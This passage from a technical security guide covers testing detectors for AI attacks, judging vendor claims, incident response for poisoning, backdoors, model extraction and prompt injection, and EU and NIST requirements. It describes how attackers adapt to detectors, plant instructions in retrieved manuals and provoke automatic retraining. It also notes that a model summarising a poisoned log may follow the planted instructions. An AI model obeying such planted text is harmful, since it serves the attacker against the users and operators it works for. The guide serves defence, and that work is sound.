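When testing fixed rules, varying the attack matters more than repeating it. A rule that detects one shell will keep detecting that shell, but it may miss a Python script that does the same job.

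The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, practical drills that measure response times, and simulated attacks that include prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction. It does not specify sample sizes or pass marks for these, so each team has to choose its own.

### What a clean result proves

If a detector misses a share m of attacks, the chance that it misses none of n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

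m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 100 trials, the retailer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3%. With 300 trials, the limit falls to about 1%.

A test that allows no misses can reject a good detector. One that misses 1% of attacks has only a 37% chance of catching all 100 attacks in a test. The table therefore allows some misses. With four misses in 100 trials, or 20 in 300, the tester can still conclude at the same level of confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

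The trials have to be independent, which makes them easy to overcount. If a tester makes ten versions of each of ten photographs, the detector may catch or miss all ten versions of a photograph together. The 100 results may then provide little more evidence than ten trials, which give a limit of 26% on the miss rate. An extraction campaign of 50,000 questions is a single trial, because the detector either notices the campaign or doesn't. If it detects five campaigns out of five, its miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Running five campaigns can therefore reveal a broken detector, but it can't show that a working one is reliable.

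None of these limits applies to an attacker who adapts to the detector, because the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the test attacks. A real attacker can keep trying until something works, then reuse it. If a detector misses 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. Blacklight's results were perfect against fixed attacks but collapsed once attackers adapted to it.

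A separate test can measure this. The retailer gives a skilled tester full knowledge of the detector and a fixed budget, for example one week and 10,000 queries, and records how much of the budget the tester uses before first succeeding. This estimates how much effort an attacker would need. Another tester might find a method that takes less effort, so the estimate isn't a firm minimum, even if the first tester fails.

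### Questions for a vendor

The same arithmetic applies to vendors' figures. A vendor that caught 50 of 50 attacks has shown only that its miss rate is below about 6% for attacks like those 50.

Sysdig's product page *Protect AI without putting on the brakes* promises "no compromise security for AI workloads". The table applies five questions to that claim.

| Question | Why it matters | Sysdig's published answer |
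|---|---|---|
| Which telemetry does the product read? | It can't detect an attack that leaves the telemetry unchanged | Internet exposure, vulnerable packages, configuration, permissions and runtime events |
| On which attacks did someone test it? | "AI threats" may mean ordinary break-ins | No test; the examples include shell access and remote file copying |
| What was the false-positive rate, and on whose traffic? | Rare attacks make even a low rate expensive | None given |
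| Who ran the test? | Vendors choose conditions that suit their products | No tester named |
| Did the attackers know how the detector works? | Fixed attacks overstate protection | No answer |

The claim is plausible for the first two rows of the retailer's map, which cover a break-in and the copying of weights. Sysdig also offers rules for risky actions by coding agents, which could matter if the retailer's developers use such agents. Sysdig doesn't mention adversarial inputs, poisoning or model extraction, so a buyer should leave those cells at "no".

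A product page is a short advertisement, and the company may have test results it would share with a customer. With its prompt-reading product, CrowdStrike has a better answer to the first question for a chat model, but its announcement also leaves the other four unanswered.

If a vendor can't answer, the retailer can ask for a trial and run the relevant exercises on its own test cluster. It should choose the attacks and keep them secret until the trial starts, so the vendor can't tune the product to them.

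### Why restarting and blocking often fail

Kubernetes makes it easy to delete a suspicious pod and start a new one. After a break-in, this removes whatever the intruder installed in the container. But if the model's weights contain a backdoor, the new pod will load it again from storage. Returning to an earlier manifest may not help either, because if the manifest identifies the weights by a storage folder instead of a fixed hash, the pod will load whatever the folder now contains.

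Blocking an internet address also does little against an adversarial photograph, which works because of its pixels and can be sent just as effectively from another address or account. Closing an account doesn't undo the copying of a model, and an instruction planted in a manual affects every customer whose question retrieves it.

The response therefore has to remove whatever made the attack work. In the table, a tenant is a group of users, such as the retailer's staff, that shares the service with other groups.

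| Attack | First response | Before normal service resumes | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in or copied weights | Isolate the pod and revoke every key it held | Deploy a corrected image | The pod's disk and memory; process and network records |
| Adversarial photograph | Send similar claims to staff | Add altered photographs to training and test again | The uploaded file, byte for byte; scores; model hash |
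| Poisoning or backdoor | Roll back to a verified model | Remove the hostile data and retrain | The poisoned weights, dataset snapshot and origin records |
| Model extraction | Limit or suspend the linked accounts | Return less detail and tighten limits | Queries, answers, and payment or address links |
| Recovery of training data | Suspend the account and block the leaked text | Retrain without the exposed records | The exact answers, and a list of the people affected |
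| Direct prompt injection | End the session and disable the model's tools | Reduce the model's permissions | The conversation, system prompt and tool calls |
| Indirect prompt injection | Withdraw the document from the search database | Check every answer that used it | The document, its hash and the requests that retrieved it |
| Inputs that waste computation, or interference between customers | Isolate the tenant on a separate copy of the engine | Correct the limits or the engine | Overlapping requests, token counts and exact times |

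The photograph has to be the original upload, because resizing or compressing it can destroy the alteration.

### Rolling back to a clean model

Suppose the retailer discovers that a fraudulent account planted a backdoor in the refund classifier. It could respond in five steps:

1. It stops automatic refunds and sends claims to staff.
2. It copies the current weights and records their hash.
3. It looks up the account's first upload. If that was on 12 May and retraining takes place on the first of each month, the model from 1 May is the newest one without the account's data.
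4. It verifies that model's signature and deploys it by its hash, then sends it the photograph that exposed the backdoor. If the trigger still works, the poisoning began earlier or came from another account.
5. It removes the account's photographs from the training data before the next retraining.

For this to work, the retailer needs to keep enough old models. If it keeps only three and discovers the fraud after six months, it has no clean model to restore.

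The Coalition for Secure AI likewise recommends rolling back to a secure version, removing poisoned data and then trying to reproduce the attack. For a document store, it recommends rebuilding the embeddings. Otherwise, a manual's passages could stay in the search database after its original file is deleted.

### Preserving evidence

The Coalition advises taking forensic copies before containing an incident. That makes sense for weights and databases, but a stolen key needs to be revoked immediately. The retailer can meet both needs by continuously sending logs to a separate system, so that staff don't have to copy them during an emergency.

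Investigators need a record of the answer a customer received, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The Coalition also warns that AI tools for analysing evidence can become targets. If staff ask a language model to summarise a log that contains a prompt injection, the model may follow the attacker's instructions. The analysis model should therefore run in isolation, without credentials or tools.

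### How far the Coalition's framework goes

The framework's response plan covers language models, document retrieval and agents. Its list of incidents includes attacks that fool a model with small changes to an input, but its containment advice has no entry for image classifiers, so the retailer has to write that part itself.

Some of the advice is also weak. For a basic language model, the Coalition suggests lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. This makes answers more repeatable, but a model can follow a planted instruction just as well at a low temperature.

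The Coalition supplies sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for response steps that software can carry out. The playbook for prompt injection quarantines the session if the attack came from the user, and filters or removes the retrieved document if the attack came from there. The playbook for poisoned training data scans the dataset, has a person review the scores and then ends without removing data or rolling back a model.

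The prompt-injection playbook also uses a step type called "decision", which isn't among the step types the Coalition lists for CACAO. Software that enforces the format may reject the playbook, so teams should test playbooks before relying on them.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. In the Coalition's example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and the legal team gives advice. If an attack happens on a Sunday night, they may all be off work. The retailer could authorise the security analyst on duty to take reversible steps, such as sending refund claims to staff.

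### When the attacker wants the response

Automatic responses save time, but an attacker may be able to trigger them on purpose. In the Kubeflow experiment, adversarial retraining starts when accuracy falls by more than five percentage points. A service that receives 1,000 photographs a day would reach that point after about 50 extra wrong answers.

Bouras and colleagues trained the original model for 10 passes through the data and the hardened one for 20, with 20 attack steps for each batch of images. Each retraining therefore takes roughly 40 times as much computation as the original training, so an attacker could occupy a GPU with a few photographs. If retraining doesn't restore the accuracy, the new model may trigger another retraining as soon as it goes live.

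Retraining can also make the model worse. As the defence budget rose from 0.10 to 0.30, errors on clean images increased from 0.63% to 1.45%. An attacker who triggered the strongest defence would more than double the errors on honest customers' images, although both rates are low. The hardened model starts from the old model's weights, so a backdoor in the old model might survive. If a company includes recent uploads in emergency retraining, an attacker could use the retraining to poison the model. Bouras and colleagues did not test any of these attacks.

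Blocking can harm innocent users. Suppose a supplier's manual contains a planted instruction and 2,000 customers a day ask questions that retrieve it. A rule that suspends every account involved in a prompt injection would lock out those customers and leave the manual in place. An attacker on a shared office network might also get everyone on it blocked.

A simple test for automatic action is whether

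p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of alerts that are real, H is the harm prevented by acting on a real one, and C is the cost of acting on a false one. In the earlier screening example, 95 of 10,094 alerts were real. If each wrongful suspension costs the retailer $20, automatic suspension makes sense only if a typical attack would do more than about $2,100 of damage. An attacker can lower p at any time by causing more false alarms.

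The retailer can reduce the risk in several ways:

- It can limit emergency retraining to once a day and use only a signed snapshot of the data.
- It can test each retrained model on clean photographs and let a person approve its deployment.
- It can make the automatic step mild and temporary, for example by holding a refund instead of closing an account.
- It can remove models with known weaknesses from the list of approved versions, so that an attacker can't gain anything by provoking a rollback.

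### What the EU AI Act requires

The legal requirement that most closely addresses these attacks is Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*). It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

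The list does not name prompt injection. It probably falls under the general duty, and perhaps under inputs designed to make a model err. Extraction fits most naturally as an attack on confidentiality.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
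|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that retrains a model every month should ask a lawyer whether that counts as a significant change.

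The retailer's damage classifier and product chat model are probably not high-risk, so Article 15(5) is unlikely to apply to them. If the retailer used a model on the same cluster to screen job applicants, the article would probably apply to that model.

The Act does not specify a detection rate, a false-positive rate or a number of test trials. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and the 2026 regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. For now, a company has to justify its own thresholds for passing a test.

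Article 15(4) deals separately with errors and faults. It also requires systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes between adversarial changes and natural ones, such as a shift in the data. Tests on dark or blurred photographs from honest customers show how a system handles natural changes, so a company needs separate tests for deliberate attacks.

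Data protection law already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. If the chat model leaks customers' conversations, the retailer may have to report a personal data breach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally allows 72 hours after the retailer becomes aware of the breach, so the incident record should include the time it became aware.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is writing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The project's page is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Older documents use the old name, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

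The latest overlay document on that page is a January outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) planned to release a full public draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 and final versions in 2027. That quarter ended in June, but the page lists no full draft. The outline could guide the retailer's work on its classifier, but the overlay for generative AI, which would cover the chat model, comes later.

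The outline covers 11 sample controls and assumes that an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate impact. Six of the 11 aren't among those standard controls, including minimum quality scores before deployment and tests for leaks of information about the model.

A company can have a control in place and still have a gap. A runtime detection tool may satisfy the general version of SI-04(02), the standard control for automated system monitoring. The outline extends this control to poisoning and evasion attempts, which such a tool can't detect in ordinary requests. An auditor who only checks whether the control exists could miss the gap.

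Matching attack numbers isn't enough to establish coverage either. The outline links SI-04(02) only to NISTAML.031, model extraction, although the control's text also names poisoning and evasion. It also links a denial-of-service control to NISTAML.031, although that control's text warns against a service harming itself through uncontrolled model updates. These may be mistakes in an early draft, but a vendor that copied the numbers into a coverage table would repeat them.

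### What a container toolset can evidence

The table combines the duties in Article 15(5) with related controls from NIST's outline.

| Duty | What container tools can show | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resist break-ins and limit access (Article 15(5), AC-06) | Most of it: scan results, permissions, blocked workloads and alerts | Evidence that staff responded in time |
| Scan for vulnerabilities (RA-05) | Flaws in libraries and server software | Scans of model files, repeated after significant model changes |
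| Address poisoned training data (Article 15(5), SI-04(02)) | Unauthorised writes to files on monitored machines | Origin records, signed snapshots and poisoning tests |
| Address poisoned models (Article 15(5)) | A signed image and, with extra rules, a signed model | Backdoor scans and the publisher's records |
| Address adversarial examples (Article 15(5), SI-04(02)) | Nothing direct | Test results, including an adaptive test, and records of held claims |
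| Protect confidentiality (Article 15(5), SC-07(10)) | Copied weight files and unusual transfers | Query records and tests for extraction and leaked training data |
| Prevent overload, including from retraining (SC-05(03)) | Resource use and the start of each retraining job | Times for individual requests, and a limit on automatic retraining |
| Meet quality scores before deployment (SA-15(01)) | That an approved model entered the cluster | The test report behind the approval |

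Admission control can connect the two kinds of evidence. The retailer's pipeline could sign a test report that contains the model's hash, and a policy with custom rules could block any model that lacks a signed report. The cluster's records would then show that every deployed model had a report, but the retailer would still have to show that the tests were good enough.
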